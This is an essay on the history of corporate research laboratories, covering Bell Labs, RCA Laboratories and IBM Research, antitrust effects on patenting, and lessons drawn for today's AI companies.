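Claude Shannon chose his own research problem. In 1939, as a student at MIT, he wrote to the engineer Vannevar Bush that he was working on a general theory of how systems transmit messages. He joined Bell Labs in 1941 and spent the war on anti-aircraft gun control and secret communications. His classified 1945 report on cryptography already contained many of the theory's ideas. He published the theory in 1948 in AT&T's quarterly, *The Bell System Technical Journal*, in the same issue as a study of how subscribers' dialling habits affected the network.

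No manager had asked for a theory or set a date for one, but Shannon had predecessors at the company. *A History of the Theory of Information* (Cherry, 1951) describes the work before his, including that of two AT&T engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, in the 1920s. Hartley measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages a sender could have chosen. If each of n symbols can take s values, there are sⁿ possible messages, so the amount of information is n log s.

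Shannon's main addition was probability, since a message that everyone expects carries little information. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its average information per symbol, or entropy, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A source that produces "0" 90 percent of the time and "1" 10 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so a good code can store 1,000 of its symbols in about 470 bits.

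He also calculated the most information a noisy line can carry. For a line with bandwidth W and a ratio S/N of signal power to noise power, in the standard case of random noise, the capacity is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N).

Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a capacity, C. At any rate below C, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes, and above C no code can. Engineers had assumed that they could keep reducing errors only by sending ever more slowly. For a telephone line 3,000 hertz wide, with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, C is about 30,000 bits per second.

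Shannon proved that good codes exist by showing that codes chosen at random work well on average, but nobody could decode a long random code in practice. Around 1960, Robert Gallager at MIT found a family of codes that could come close to Shannon's limit, but the computers of the time couldn't handle them. Engineers in France came close to the limit in practice in 1993, forty-five years after Shannon's paper.

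Shannon's information theory needed paper, time and good colleagues, all of which a professor could have had. Norbert Wiener was developing a related statistical treatment of signals at MIT during World War II. Bell Labs gave Shannon a salary that didn't depend on finishing the theory, and a reason to care about noise in telephone lines. The theory is a clearer example of the laboratory's tolerance for risk than the transistor, because the laboratory could not expect a product from it.

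### The Picturephone and the waveguide

AT&T showed its video telephone, the Picturephone, at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970 for $160 a month. Planners expected a million sets by 1980. Fewer than 500 were ever in use at once, and estimates of the project's cost reach about $500 million.

Gertner calls the Picturephone "too expensive and clunky for its day". Its picture signal used about as much of the network as a hundred ordinary calls, and a set was of little use to a customer unless the people they wanted to see had one too. The engineering worked well enough, but AT&T had misjudged what customers wanted, and with few competitors it had little practice at finding out.

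Another long project failed for technical reasons. Bell Labs worked for decades on hollow metal waveguides that would carry huge numbers of calls as radio waves. Charles Kao, at a British laboratory, argued in 1966 that glass fibres could do the job with light, and the American company Corning made a good enough fibre in 1970. Bell Labs switched to fibre and contributed a good deal to it, but it had put much of its effort into the wrong technology. The AI companies will have done the same if they are wrong about the Transformer.

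Both projects had money from a monopoly, able engineers, a practical purpose and a factory ready to make the equipment, so those advantages don't guarantee success. People who credit the laboratory's record to such advantages usually start with its successes.

### Explanations for the record

Monopoly profits clearly helped Bell Labs pursue long projects. It worked out the idea of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. But many countries had telephone monopolies, and Gertner notes that other telephone companies did not do the kind of early research on solids and communication theory that Bell Labs did. The contrast isn't complete, since engineers at the British Post Office built Colossus, an early electronic computer, during the Second World War. It still suggests that monopoly profits made such research possible but were not enough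 without someone like Kelly who wanted it done.

Freedom to choose topics explains information theory better than it explains the transistor. Shannon followed his own interests for nine years. Kelly gave the transistor group its direction and, according to Pierce, expected people to obey him on the "nature and direction of technical programs". Teal was right about his crystals, but his managers were slow to see it. Most Bell Labs employees had a specified job, and only the small research area had much freedom over topics. According to notes on Gertner's *The Idea Factory*, researchers were also free to go straight to whoever in the building could help, which may have mattered as much.

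Many insiders attributed Bell Labs' success mainly to its supply of practical problems. The Nobel laureate Arno Penzias told Gertner that Bell Labs was "a problem-rich environment". Nobody had built a national telephone network before, so ordinary engineering questions often turned out to be scientific ones. The same focus on practical problems could make managers miss things, such as the value of the Arpanet, the computer network that led to the internet. AI companies also have plenty of practical problems, so this is probably the easiest part of the Bell Labs arrangement for them to reproduce.

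The effect of talent is harder to separate from that of other factors. Kelly toured universities during the Depression and hired Shockley, Pierce and others when few employers had money to hire. In 1950 the laboratory had about 2,000 scientists and engineers, roughly 1 percent of the national total, and Watzinger and colleagues count four future Nobel laureates among them. Bell Labs may therefore have received credit for work its people would have done anywhere.

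Bardeen did major work both at Bell Labs and at a university. He left for the University of Illinois in 1951 after friction with Shockley, which PBS (1999) says Kelly did nothing to resolve. At Illinois he worked out the theory of superconductivity with a postdoctoral researcher, Leon Cooper, and a doctoral student, Robert Schrieffer. The theory won him a second Nobel Prize in physics, and he is still the only person with two in that field. One career is weak evidence, but his best work evidently didn't depend on a corporate laboratory. The transistor, however, needed chemists and engineers whom a university department at the time would have struggled to assemble.

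Bell Labs also benefited from timing. In 1948 two German physicists working in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built an amplifier similar to the transistor, and researchers at Purdue had seen odd behaviour in germanium that the same mechanism explains. Somebody else would probably have invented a transistor within a few years. Bell Labs, unlike the Purdue researchers, had Western Electric to manufacture it. Lucky timing explains one or two inventions better than it explains a run of them over fifty years, although many of those inventions came from the same period in electronics.

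The explanations for Bell Labs' success seem to depend on one another. Without the telephone network, its talented researchers would have had fewer good problems to work on, and without Kelly, the telephone company would have bought better vacuum tubes instead of trying to replace them. We can't tell how much each factor mattered from Bell Labs alone, because all of them were present at once and no otherwise identical lab lacked just one.

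### The 1956 consent decree

In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, arguing that the company was shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied for a mild outcome. Under a consent decree in January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of other businesses and license its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3 percent of all American patents in force.

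Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether the patents had held back other inventors. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 other patents from the same year and technology class that had received equally many citations up to 1949. Citations to the two groups followed the same path until 1954. From 1955, when companies could already expect the settlement, inventors outside AT&T cited the Bell patents more than the matched patents.

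| Who cited the Bell patents | Change, 1955 to 1960 |
|---|---|
| All outside companies and inventors | 17% more |
| Young, small companies and individual inventors | 32% more |
| Other outside companies | 6% more |
| Four companies that already had access | No clear change |

The last row is a check on whether Bell's technologies had simply become more popular in 1955. If they had, those four companies, which included RCA and General Electric, should also have cited them more.

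There were only about 1,000 extra citations in total, or one for every eight licensed patents. Watzinger and colleagues value the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion, assuming that nobody would have made any of those inventions without the decree. Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications. AT&T still owned the telephone companies that bought the equipment, so rivals had little use for free telephone patents because they had nobody to sell the equipment to.

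The transistor had spread earlier, for related reasons. With the lawsuit pending, AT&T's managers didn't want high prices to draw attention to the company's power. In April 1952 they invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course on making transistors, and 30 companies each paid a $25,000 advance for a licence. Citations to transistor patents rose by about half from 1953 and didn't jump again when the licences became free in 1956. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, conclude that the teaching and the licences both helped the transistor spread. The size of the rise is uncertain because few inventions are comparable to the transistor.

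Much of the work that made the transistor a major advance therefore happened outside AT&T, at companies such as Texas Instruments, which Teal joined in 1953, and later Intel. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said the antitrust suit let the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

The effects of the decree also show how much AT&T's research depended on appropriability, the share of the gain it could keep. AT&T lost royalties on all its existing patents, but its total patenting barely changed, and the laboratory's staff doubled between 1950 and 1960. Its inventors did move towards telecommunications, the only business AT&T was now allowed to enter. A company that had to fund research from sales in open markets would have had much more reason to cut back.

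### The 1984 break-up

A second lawsuit, filed in 1974, ended with AT&T agreeing in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. The separation took effect in January 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs and Western Electric, but the local companies could now buy equipment from anyone. The share of their equipment that they bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

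Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in narrow technology groups where AT&T had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with patenting in other groups in the same broader categories. Patenting by American inventors followed the same trend in both sets of groups until the breakup was announced, then rose 19 percent more in AT&T's groups, or about 1,065 extra patents a year through 1990. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 31 percent.

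Companies outside AT&T accounted for all of the increase. About 63 percent of it came from firms that already held patents and 37 percent from firms that held none. Patents also covered about 7 percent more of the small subject categories within AT&T's fields, which Watzinger and Schnitzer take as a sign that the monopoly had tried too few approaches. They illustrate why it might have done so with an answering machine that a Bell Labs engineer built in 1934. AT&T kept the machine secret because managers feared that people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded.

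Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that AT&T and its successor companies produced about 107 fewer patents a year, or 24 percent, than a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched AT&T's patenting before 1982. But the successors' highly cited patents rose by about 16 a year, from an earlier average of 42.5. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990, including Yann LeCun's on convolutional networks, later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards.

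Other things changed at the same time. Commercial cellular service began in the United States in 1983, which would have drawn inventors into these fields. Software patents and new rules on data services arrived around 1980, and leaving out software and data patents reduces the estimate to 16 percent. Research spending by other telecommunications companies rose from about 4 percent of sales to 6 percent, which makes it less likely that companies were just filing more patents on the same amount of work.

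The study stops in 1990, which is too early to judge the loss people feared, because a laboratory that gave up long-term projects would keep producing results from old ones for years. AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs in 1996, and the laboratory shrank steadily before becoming part of Nokia. Patent counts are also a poor way to detect a decline in work like information theory, which Shannon published in a journal.

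The two studies suggest that a monopoly's laboratory can produce remarkable inventions while the monopoly reduces invention by everyone else. They also suggest that in 1956 Bell Labs' research mostly benefited small firms in industries AT&T couldn't enter, and that after 1982 it mostly benefited AT&T's competitors.

### A model for companies with competitors?

The obvious objection to copying Bell Labs is that no company facing competition could do it. A frontier lab that spent twenty years on something its customers didn't need yet would run out of money or lose those customers to a rival. Gertner partly agrees, and calls the monopoly's long time horizon the most fortunate part of the laboratory's situation. In his 2012 book, he also asked whether the country still needs such an organisation when it has venture capital and successful technology companies. Corneliussen (2013), in *Is legendary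 Bell Labs the US’s “gold standard for innovation”?*, takes this question from a review by Venkatesh Narayanamurti, a Harvard professor who had worked at Bell Labs.

Gertner's 2026 article instead emphasises that researchers worked next to a factory and a telephone network that would use their ideas if they were good. Companies facing competition can copy that arrangement, and frontier labs largely have. The same people can invent a training method, test it on a large model and see millions of customers use the result. Gertner's point accounts well for useful improvements, but it doesn't explain who would pay for the years when there is nothing to deploy.

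In their 2021 book *The Genesis of Technoscientific Revolutions*, Narayanamurti and Jeffrey Tsao, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, argue that research and development need different management. They think research should be protected from development schedules but stay in close contact with people who have practical problems, and that funders should support good people and let them change direction. This does not require a monopoly. A government or a foundation could fund it, but would have to keep paying when results are slow, as telephone customers did at Bell Labs.

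The cost may be smaller than the objection assumes. If AT&T spent 2.5 percent of its turnover on research and development, and a tenth of that on research, the research cost 0.25 percent of turnover. A competitive company that earns a 10 percent profit on sales could spend the same share of turnover by using 2.5 percent of its profit. Many large companies could afford this, so they are probably reluctant more because others would share the benefits, as Arrow argued, than because of the cost.

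Google is perhaps the closest recent comparison. Like AT&T, it had a dominant and very profitable business, and newer companies built on its Transformer much as Texas Instruments and Intel built on the transistor. AT&T could accept this because it kept its telephone customers whatever others did with its inventions. Google now competes with the companies that used the Transformer, so it has more reason to withhold results.

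## RCA Laboratories and IBM Research

RCA and IBM each dominated an industry for decades and ran a large central laboratory, but unlike AT&T, they sold most of their products to customers who could buy from someone else. Their laboratories are therefore a closer match for those of today's AI companies than Bell Labs is.

Graham's *The Business of Research* (1986) follows RCA's attempt to sell a home video player. She began the study in 1976, when the company's managers still expected the player to succeed, whereas accounts of failed projects usually begin after the failure, when everyone involved has an explanation ready. She interviewed more than forty people. RCA could correct the facts in her account, but the interpretation was her own.

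### Selling research to competitors

RCA's competitors paid for much of its research through patent royalties. In the 1920s RCA controlled the main American radio patents, many of which came from General Electric and Westinghouse, its early owners. From 1927 it licensed the whole package to other radio makers for 7.5 percent of their sales, with a minimum of $100,000 a year. Graham reports that royalties rose from $136,000 in 1926 to more than $3 million in 1927, and peaked at more than $7 million around 1930.

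The licences largely solved the problem Arrow described, because most companies that used RCA's discoveries had to pay for them. They also discouraged radio research at other companies, which couldn't expect to recover its cost.

In 1934 David Sarnoff, who ran RCA from 1930 to 1967, set up a central research budget of $880,000, funded by the royalties and a matching charge on RCA's own divisions. It was the Depression, and RCA's factory managers didn't want to pay for long-term work. Sarnoff later recalled that "we cut everything but research". In 1941 RCA made research a separate department, with its own site in Princeton, New Jersey.

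Researchers with outside money didn't have to please the product divisions, whose staff came to call the laboratory "the country club". An antitrust judgment ended the licences in the United States in 1958, but RCA kept licensing its technology abroad, especially in Japan. Graham argues that this helped create RCA's strongest competitors.

### Colour television

In 1928 the engineer Vladimir Zworykin told Sarnoff that a commercial television system would take four men and $100,000. RCA spent $9 million to $10 million before the picture was good enough for home entertainment, and another $4 million before it made a profit.

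Colour television was harder. In April 1950 RCA demonstrated its system to the Federal Communications Commission, which was choosing a national standard. The monkeys on the screen were green and the bananas were blue, and the commission chose a rival system from the broadcaster CBS. Sarnoff congratulated the engineers on their progress, promised to keep fighting and gave each a bonus. One engineer recalled his as the largest cheque he ever received from RCA.

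In Gross and Bergstrom's model, an employer who can see effort should do this. Sarnoff had visited the laboratory every week at the height of the work, so he knew that the engineers hadn't been idle.

The commission reversed its decision in December 1953, and RCA began selling colour sets the next year for about $1,000. Few people bought them, and the other manufacturers soon withdrew. According to Weber's *David Sarnoff, Display Industry Visionary* (2018), Time magazine called colour television "the most resounding industrial flop of 1956". RCA didn't break even on colour sets until 1962. In 1964 it was the only supplier of colour picture tubes and was selling them to 20 other set makers.

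RCA was patient with a good idea here and made the profit itself. It could wait partly because it owned the NBC network, which broadcast in colour at a loss when advertisers wouldn't pay for it. Sarnoff also stayed in charge long enough to see colour become profitable. An AI company whose investors expect progress every year would struggle to accept eight years of losses on a finished product.

### The liquid crystal display

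A liquid crystal flows like a liquid, but its molecules line up somewhat as they do in a solid crystal. An electric field can turn the molecules, which changes how light passes through them. An Austrian botanist discovered the first such material in 1888, and for most of the next eighty years liquid crystals were a scientific curiosity.

In 1962 Richard Williams, a researcher at RCA, put a thin layer of liquid crystal between two glass plates, applied a voltage and saw a regular pattern appear. He recognised that the effect could be used to control light, but the material had to be hotter than boiling water.

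George Heilmeier took up the idea in 1964. RCA had paid for his doctorate at Princeton, and he had left an established field, solid-state microwave devices, for something riskier. He and his colleagues first made a cell that changed from red to colourless with less than 10 volts, then found materials that turned from clear to milky white. By 1966 the laboratory's chemists had mixtures that worked at room temperature. RCA announced the liquid crystal display (LCD) in May 1968 and suggested uses from wristwatches to pocket televisions.

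RCA gave the job of making displays to its semiconductor division, whose staff objected that liquid crystals were dirty by semiconductor standards, hard to manufacture and easy to copy. Senior managers eventually rejected the idea because it threatened the picture-tube business, according to *The History of Liquid-Crystal Displays*, a paper by Kawamoto, an engineer who worked at RCA and later at Sharp. Heilmeier left in 1970 for a White House fellowship and didn't return. Kawamoto relies largely on Heilmeier's account, and the managers might have told the story differently.

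Late in 1968 Tadashi Sasaki, an executive at Sharp, visited RCA and offered to pay whatever it cost to develop a display for a pocket calculator. RCA was interested only in displays for Timex watches and thought liquid crystals responded too slowly for a calculator. Sharp started its own research in 1970 under Tomio Wada, a chemical engineer who had never heard of liquid crystals. His team worked through some 3,000 materials to imitate RCA's secret mixture.

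Sharp's calculator, launched in May 1973, was 2.1 centimetres thick and ran for 100 hours on one small battery. Its low-power circuits, known as CMOS, also originated partly at RCA. When James Tietjen, who later headed the Princeton laboratory, saw the calculator in Sharp's museum, he complained that both technologies had started in his laboratory and ended up at Sharp.

RCA also missed an improvement from one of its own researchers. In 1969 the theorist Wolfgang Helfrich thought of a display in which the molecules form a twist between two polarising filters. Weber says nobody at RCA was interested, because the two filters made the display more complicated and expensive than the existing one. Helfrich moved to the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in 1970 and explained the idea to the experimentalist Martin Schadt. They had a working prototype within weeks, and the twisted design made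 RCA's version obsolete.

Helfrich's idea needed only a few weeks' work to test, so a shortage of money can't explain why RCA ignored it. People at the laboratory seem to have compared an untried design with one they had already spent four years improving, as speech recognition researchers did before neural networks.

Williams himself thought RCA would never have made a commercial success of liquid crystals. Large screens needed new materials from Europe and a way to put a thin-film transistor behind every pixel. Sharp didn't demonstrate a good 14-inch colour display until 1988. RCA's researchers had published the basic circuit for such screens in 1969, but the historian Benjamin Gross writes that getting from the prototypes of the 1970s to today's displays took three more decades of advances in circuits and chemistry.

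This is a good defence of RCA's decision on television, but a weaker one on calculators. Sharp was selling a product about three years after starting its research, and it had offered to pay RCA to do the work. *How RCA Fell Flat on Flat-Screen TVs*, a review in Distillations of Gross's book *The TVs of Tomorrow*, similarly criticises RCA's researchers for concentrating on a television that could hang on a wall and missing smaller products such as clocks and calculators. It also says they repeatedly underestimated the difference between a laboratory experiment and factory production.

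RCA abandoned its liquid crystal research in 1976, after funding it for more than a decade. The researchers complained about budgets and staffing throughout that time.

Some of the cuts to RCA's liquid crystal group came from losses elsewhere in the company. In 1971 RCA left the computer business and took a $250 million write-off, and Distillations describes how the staff cuts that followed hurt the group. Richard Klein, an engineer, lost his job even though he had built advertising displays that a customer, Ashley-Butler, wanted. Ashley-Butler hired him and set up a subsidiary to make the displays.

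### The VideoDisc

RCA's longest development project after colour television was the VideoDisc, a plastic disc that played films through a television set. A diamond stylus in a groove picked up changes in electrical charge, which the player turned into pictures and sound. The disc had to hold about 200 times as much information as a long-playing record.

The idea for a cheap video player came from RCA's laboratory, which needed a success. James Hillier, its head, expected the television market to decline by 1970 and wanted a new product with a market of similar size. He also wanted the rest of RCA to see the laboratory as "a life raft not an albatross". In 1964 his directors agreed to look for a way to make one, and several teams began work on different methods.

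RCA's consumer electronics division preferred magnetic tape to the disc, but many of the laboratory's researchers dismissed tape as a "spent technology". They had tried to build a tape recorder for television studios but lost to Ampex, a small Californian company, in 1956. Graham thinks the memory of that defeat influenced their judgement. RCA's headquarters eventually chose the disc.

The project survived three changes of chief executive and at least two periods when morale collapsed and work slowed. Senior management also gave it inconsistent direction. The project's development head recalls, in a memoir on the enthusiasts' site CED Magic, that late in 1978 his boss, Edgar Griffiths, had ruled out a launch. But early in 1979 Griffiths announced a rush to market. He predicted that by the tenth year RCA and its partners would sell five to six million players a year, in a business worth $7.5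 billion.

RCA launched the player in March 1981 at $500. It shipped 200,000 to dealers in the first year, but customers bought only about 100,000, although RCA had spent $20 million on advertising. Several of its main assumptions turned out to be wrong:

| What RCA assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Buyers would choose a low price over more features | Buyers seemed to prefer the more expensive disc players |
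| Videocassette recorders would remain much more expensive | Prices fell from about $1,000 to as little as $300 |
| People would want to own films | Shops rented out tapes for as little as $2 a day |
| Dealers would welcome the player | About two-thirds of them dropped it within 18 months |

In April 1984 RCA announced that it would stop making videodisc players that year, after selling about 550,000. Graham and Koepp (1984), the latter in *Slipped Disc*, both put its losses since the launch at about $580 million. *Losses Lead RCA to Cancel Videodisk Player Production* (1984), a newspaper report from the week of the decision, gives $575 million.

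The same report gives the final write-off as $94.5 million, while Graham gives $175 million. The two figures are the same loss after and before tax, at the 46 percent corporate tax rate of the time. RCA lost more than $1,000 for every player it sold, about twice the player's original price. The full cost was probably higher, because Graham's total starts at the launch and the research had begun about fifteen years earlier.

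Sources also differ on the sales target. Koepp says RCA expected to sell 500,000 players in the first year, but Graham quotes a forecast of 200,000 that Griffiths made in 1979.

Thornton Bradshaw, who became RCA's chairman in 1981, decided to cancel the videodisk. Some analysts thought he should have done so sooner. *RCA Defends Timing of Videodisk Canceling* (Salmans, 1984) reports that the prospect of losing another $100 million in the coming year finally convinced him.

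### Why RCA kept one project and dropped the other

RCA's managers made a large commercial effort for the VideoDisc but refused to make one for the LCD. One reason was that a disc player would add to the television business, and several parts of RCA could gain from it. The consumer division could make the players, the records division could make the discs, and NBC had experience with programmes. An LCD television would have replaced picture tubes, which RCA made and sold to its competitors. Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains less from an invention that replaces its existing profits fits the LCD well.

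The laboratory also had its own reason to support the VideoDisc. After losing its American licensing income, it needed a product that the rest of the company would associate with it. Graham concludes that a laboratory whose survival depends on one project can't give reliable advice about competing technologies. The researchers' jobs were more secure while the VideoDisc continued, so career risk may have kept a doubtful project alive, whereas the careerist critique usually assumes that it makes people avoid uncertain work.

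RCA's managers also kept comparing new products with television. They had seen colour sets lose money for eight years before the company made large profits from them, which may have made early losses on the VideoDisc look normal. But colour television had no strong substitute in the 1950s, while the VideoDisc competed with video cassette recorders, which could also record programmes off the air. By 1979 RCA itself was selling these recorders under the RCA name, with Matsushita making them.

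The VideoDisc looks like a worse bet in hindsight than it did in 1980, when the business press considered RCA the favourite among the disc systems and large companies such as CBS and Zenith had agreed to support its format. Roy Pollack, who ran the final stage, said later that the player would have been a huge success five years earlier. Graham partly agrees, and thinks the outcome might have been different if RCA had launched it in 1976 or even 1978. But Arthur Morowitz, who ran a chain of video shops, told Koepp it was "a dinosaur from the beginning".

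If Pollack was right, RCA was patient enough to keep funding the research but too indecisive to sell the result in time. But recorders would still have become cheaper and tape rental would still have spread, so an earlier launch might only have delayed the failure.

### Computers, an AI group and the sale of RCA

The failure of RCA's computer business did the most damage to the company's laboratory. Graham reports that 40 percent of the research centre's staff had been supporting that business when RCA abandoned it. They had to find other work at the centre, transfer or leave.

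Some computer research went on quietly. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2018), a former RCA researcher recalls that a colleague had been designing a microprocessor at home. Their managers let a small group build it but warned them not to tell anyone they were working on computers. RCA later sold a chip based on the design. The managers had protected the researchers from the company's strategy, which would have been harder under a formal system for ranking projects.

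RCA also had an early AI group in Princeton, which Saul Amarel led from the late 1950s. In his best-known paper, published in 1968, Amarel studied how the description of a problem affects how hard it is to solve. His example was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the missionaries must never be outnumbered on either bank.

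A simple program could track each person separately, which gives 64 arrangements of six people on two banks, or 128 counting the position of the boat. But the people within each group are interchangeable, so the program only needs to count them. That leaves 32 arrangements, of which 20 obey the rule. Amarel reformulated the puzzle several times in this way until solving it took little searching, and asked how a program might find such improvements itself.

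The paper became a standard reference on problem representation. RCA had no obvious way to sell the research, although Amarel's work was related to the computers the company then made. He left in 1969 to found the computer science department at Rutgers University, so a university gained the most from the group's expertise.

General Electric bought RCA in 1986. It had its own central laboratory and didn't need a second one. In 1987 RCA's Princeton laboratory became part of SRI, a non-profit research institute in California. As a contract research organisation, the laboratory had to find paying clients, and it no longer had factories of its own to use the results.

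### IBM's checkers program

Arthur Samuel joined IBM in 1949 after working at Bell Labs and the University of Illinois, where he first thought of writing a program to play checkers. His program looked several moves ahead and gave each position a score, which was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side. It learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it got from looking further ahead, then adjusting the weights to bring the two closer.

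Samuel reported in 1959 that a checkers program could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. IBM had shown the program on television in 1956, and the company's share price reportedly rose afterwards. Later programs that learned backgammon and Go used related ideas.

Other IBM researchers were working on similar problems. Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design the company's first commercial scientific computer, was one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. He also supported work on a program that proved geometry theorems.

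Around 1960, IBM ended most of this research. According to later recollections, shareholders had asked why the company was spending money on games, and its salespeople had found that customers were uneasy about machines that seemed to think. The salespeople then assured customers that computers did only what people told them to do.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly people's memories from decades later. IBM also had a commercial reason to concentrate its engineers on other work, since it was about to replace its whole range of computers with the System/360. And IBM didn't retreat completely. Samuel stayed until 1966, when he moved to Stanford, and IBM's journal published his second major paper on checkers the following year.

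If the recollections are accurate, IBM stopped this research because of how it looked, even though the programs were working. The models of Manso and of Gross and Bergstrom leave out the risk that a researcher who is protected from the consequences of technical failure can still lose a project because it embarrasses the sales department.

Two IBM researchers in Zurich won the 1986 Nobel Prize in physics for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image individual atoms. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) cites Ralph Gomory, IBM's former research director, as saying that the company played down the discovery to investors because it feared that its share price would fall. Investors might have wondered why a computer company was doing such research. This is one man's recollection, though he was in a good position to know.

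### Relational databases

In 1970 Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, California, proposed a new way to organise data. Existing databases stored records in fixed hierarchies, so a programmer had to know the path to each piece of information. In Codd's relational model, data are stored in plain tables, and a user describes the result they want. If one table lists employees and their departments, and another lists departments and their cities, a user can ask for everyone who works in Chicago, and the software works out how to find them.

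IBM already sold a successful hierarchical database, IMS, and many people in the company saw little reason to build a competitor. Critics doubted that software could choose the steps for retrieving data as efficiently as a good programmer. In the mid-1970s the San Jose laboratory built a prototype, System R, to find out. It worked well, and the researchers published their methods and an early version of SQL, the language that most databases still use.

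Larry Ellison and his partners read the published work and began selling a relational database, Oracle, in 1979. IBM released its first relational product in 1981 and DB2, a version for its large computers, in 1983. Meanwhile, academics at the University of California, Berkeley had built their own relational system, Ingres, which also led to commercial products.

IBM was slow to sell relational databases, but DB2 became one of its most important products. Oracle, however, grew into one of the world's largest software companies on an idea that IBM had paid to develop and test. The laboratory tolerated the risk well. The delay came because it was hard to persuade the company to replace a product that its customers were still buying.

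### Reduced-instruction processors

A similar delay affected processors. In the mid-1970s John Cocke and his colleagues at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, began designing a computer that used only simple instructions. The project grew out of IBM's abandoned plan for a telephone exchange. Most computers then had large sets of complicated instructions, but Cocke had noticed that programs spent most of their time on a few simple ones.

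A program's running time is the number of instructions it executes multiplied by the average number of clock cycles per instruction and the length of a cycle. Suppose a program needs 1,000 complicated instructions that take five cycles each, or 5,000 cycles. If the same program needs 1,400 simple instructions at 1.5 cycles each, it takes 2,100 cycles. If the cycles are equally long, the computer with simple instructions finishes in less than half the time, although it executes 40 percent more instructions.

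Cocke's team had a working machine, the 801, by about 1980. But IBM's main business was a family of computers that all ran the same complicated instructions, and customers had years of software that depended on those instructions. IBM's first commercial computer based on the research, released in 1986, sold poorly. Its first successful one, the RS/6000, came out in 1990.

By then universities had developed the idea separately and more openly. David Patterson's group at Berkeley named it reduced instruction set computing (RISC), and John Hennessy's group at Stanford produced a design that became the basis of the company MIPS. Sun Microsystems based its own processors on the Berkeley work. The companies that followed the academic designs had fewer existing customers to protect.

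The cancelled telephone project had given Cocke's team the problem that led to the 801. IBM's researchers kept their jobs after the cancellation and used what they had learned.

### Speech recognition and translation

IBM was more patient with speech. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist from Cornell University, joined its Yorktown Heights laboratory in 1972 and soon led a group that treated speech recognition as one of Shannon's problems. In this view a speaker has a sentence in mind, the voice and the microphone act as a noisy channel, and the computer has to recover the sentence from the sound. It looks for the word sequence W that makes

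P(W) × P(sound | W)

as large as possible. The first term is how likely the words are in ordinary language, and the second is how likely those words are to produce the sound.

Suppose a recording sounds slightly more like "wreck a nice beach" than "recognise speech", so the second term is 1.5 times larger for "wreck a nice beach". If "recognise speech" is 1,000 times more common in the computer's training text, the first term outweighs this difference and the computer chooses "recognise speech".

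IBM's researchers estimated both terms from large amounts of data and made little use of linguists' rules. James Baker had developed a similar approach at Carnegie Mellon before he joined the group, so the idea came from universities as well as from IBM. Many linguists and speech researchers doubted that counting words would achieve much. By the mid-1980s the group had a system that could take dictation with a vocabulary of thousands of words, provided the speaker paused after each one.

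In the late 1980s some of the same people, including Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, applied the method to translation. To translate a French sentence, their program searched for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. It learned the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both languages. Their main paper on the mathematics appeared in 1993.

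IBM was then in the worst crisis in its history. It lost about $5 billion in 1992 and $8 billion in 1993 as customers moved from its large computers to cheaper machines, and it cut research along with its other spending. Louis Gerstner became chief executive in April 1993, and Arora and colleagues report that he redirected research towards commercial uses in the mid-1990s.

Jelinek moved to Johns Hopkins University in 1993. Brown and Mercer left the same year for Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that traded using statistical methods. They later ran the firm together. The cuts don't explain all of these departures, since Renaissance could offer far more money than a research laboratory. But IBM lost the leaders of both projects just as the methods were becoming influential.

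IBM later sold dictation software, but others gained more from its translation work than it did. University researchers rebuilt and improved IBM's methods during the 1990s, and Google used statistical translation in its free service from 2006 until it began switching to neural networks in 2016. The group's language models, which estimated the next word from the words before it, were also predecessors of the models behind today's chatbots.

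IBM had supported the speech group for about twenty years, longer than most academic grants would have lasted, including years when many specialists thought its approach was wrong. Like Klein's support at RCA, the group's support ended for financial reasons that had little to do with the research itself. A company can keep supporting researchers when their projects fail more easily than when its main business fails.

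## Where major advances came from, counted across many cases

Historians write about Bell Labs, RCA Laboratories and IBM Research because these laboratories invented things that people still use. They usually don't write about corporate laboratories that produced little in thirty years. The historian Edgerton (2008), in *Invention*, complains that existing histories cover "only some of the technologies which were later successful". A study of only famous laboratories suffers from selection bias and can't show what caused their success, because it includes no failures for comparison.

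Luck alone could produce a few famous laboratories. Suppose 200 companies run central laboratories for fifty years, and each has a 10 percent chance of a major advance in any decade, however it is managed. The chance that a given laboratory makes at least three is about 0.9 percent, so one or two of the 200 would. People who visited those laboratories would credit their success to some feature they noticed, such as long corridors or a lenient director. To learn whether lenient directors matter, they would also have to visit laboratories that had lenient directors but made no major advances.

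Companies with research successes often had failures too. Nylon made Du Pont's research famous, and from the 1950s to the 1970s the company spent 7 percent of its turnover on research and development. Edgerton writes that at the end of the 1960s Du Pont judged its attempt to develop new products from its own research an expensive failure. By 1980 its research and development spending had fallen to 3.6 percent of turnover.

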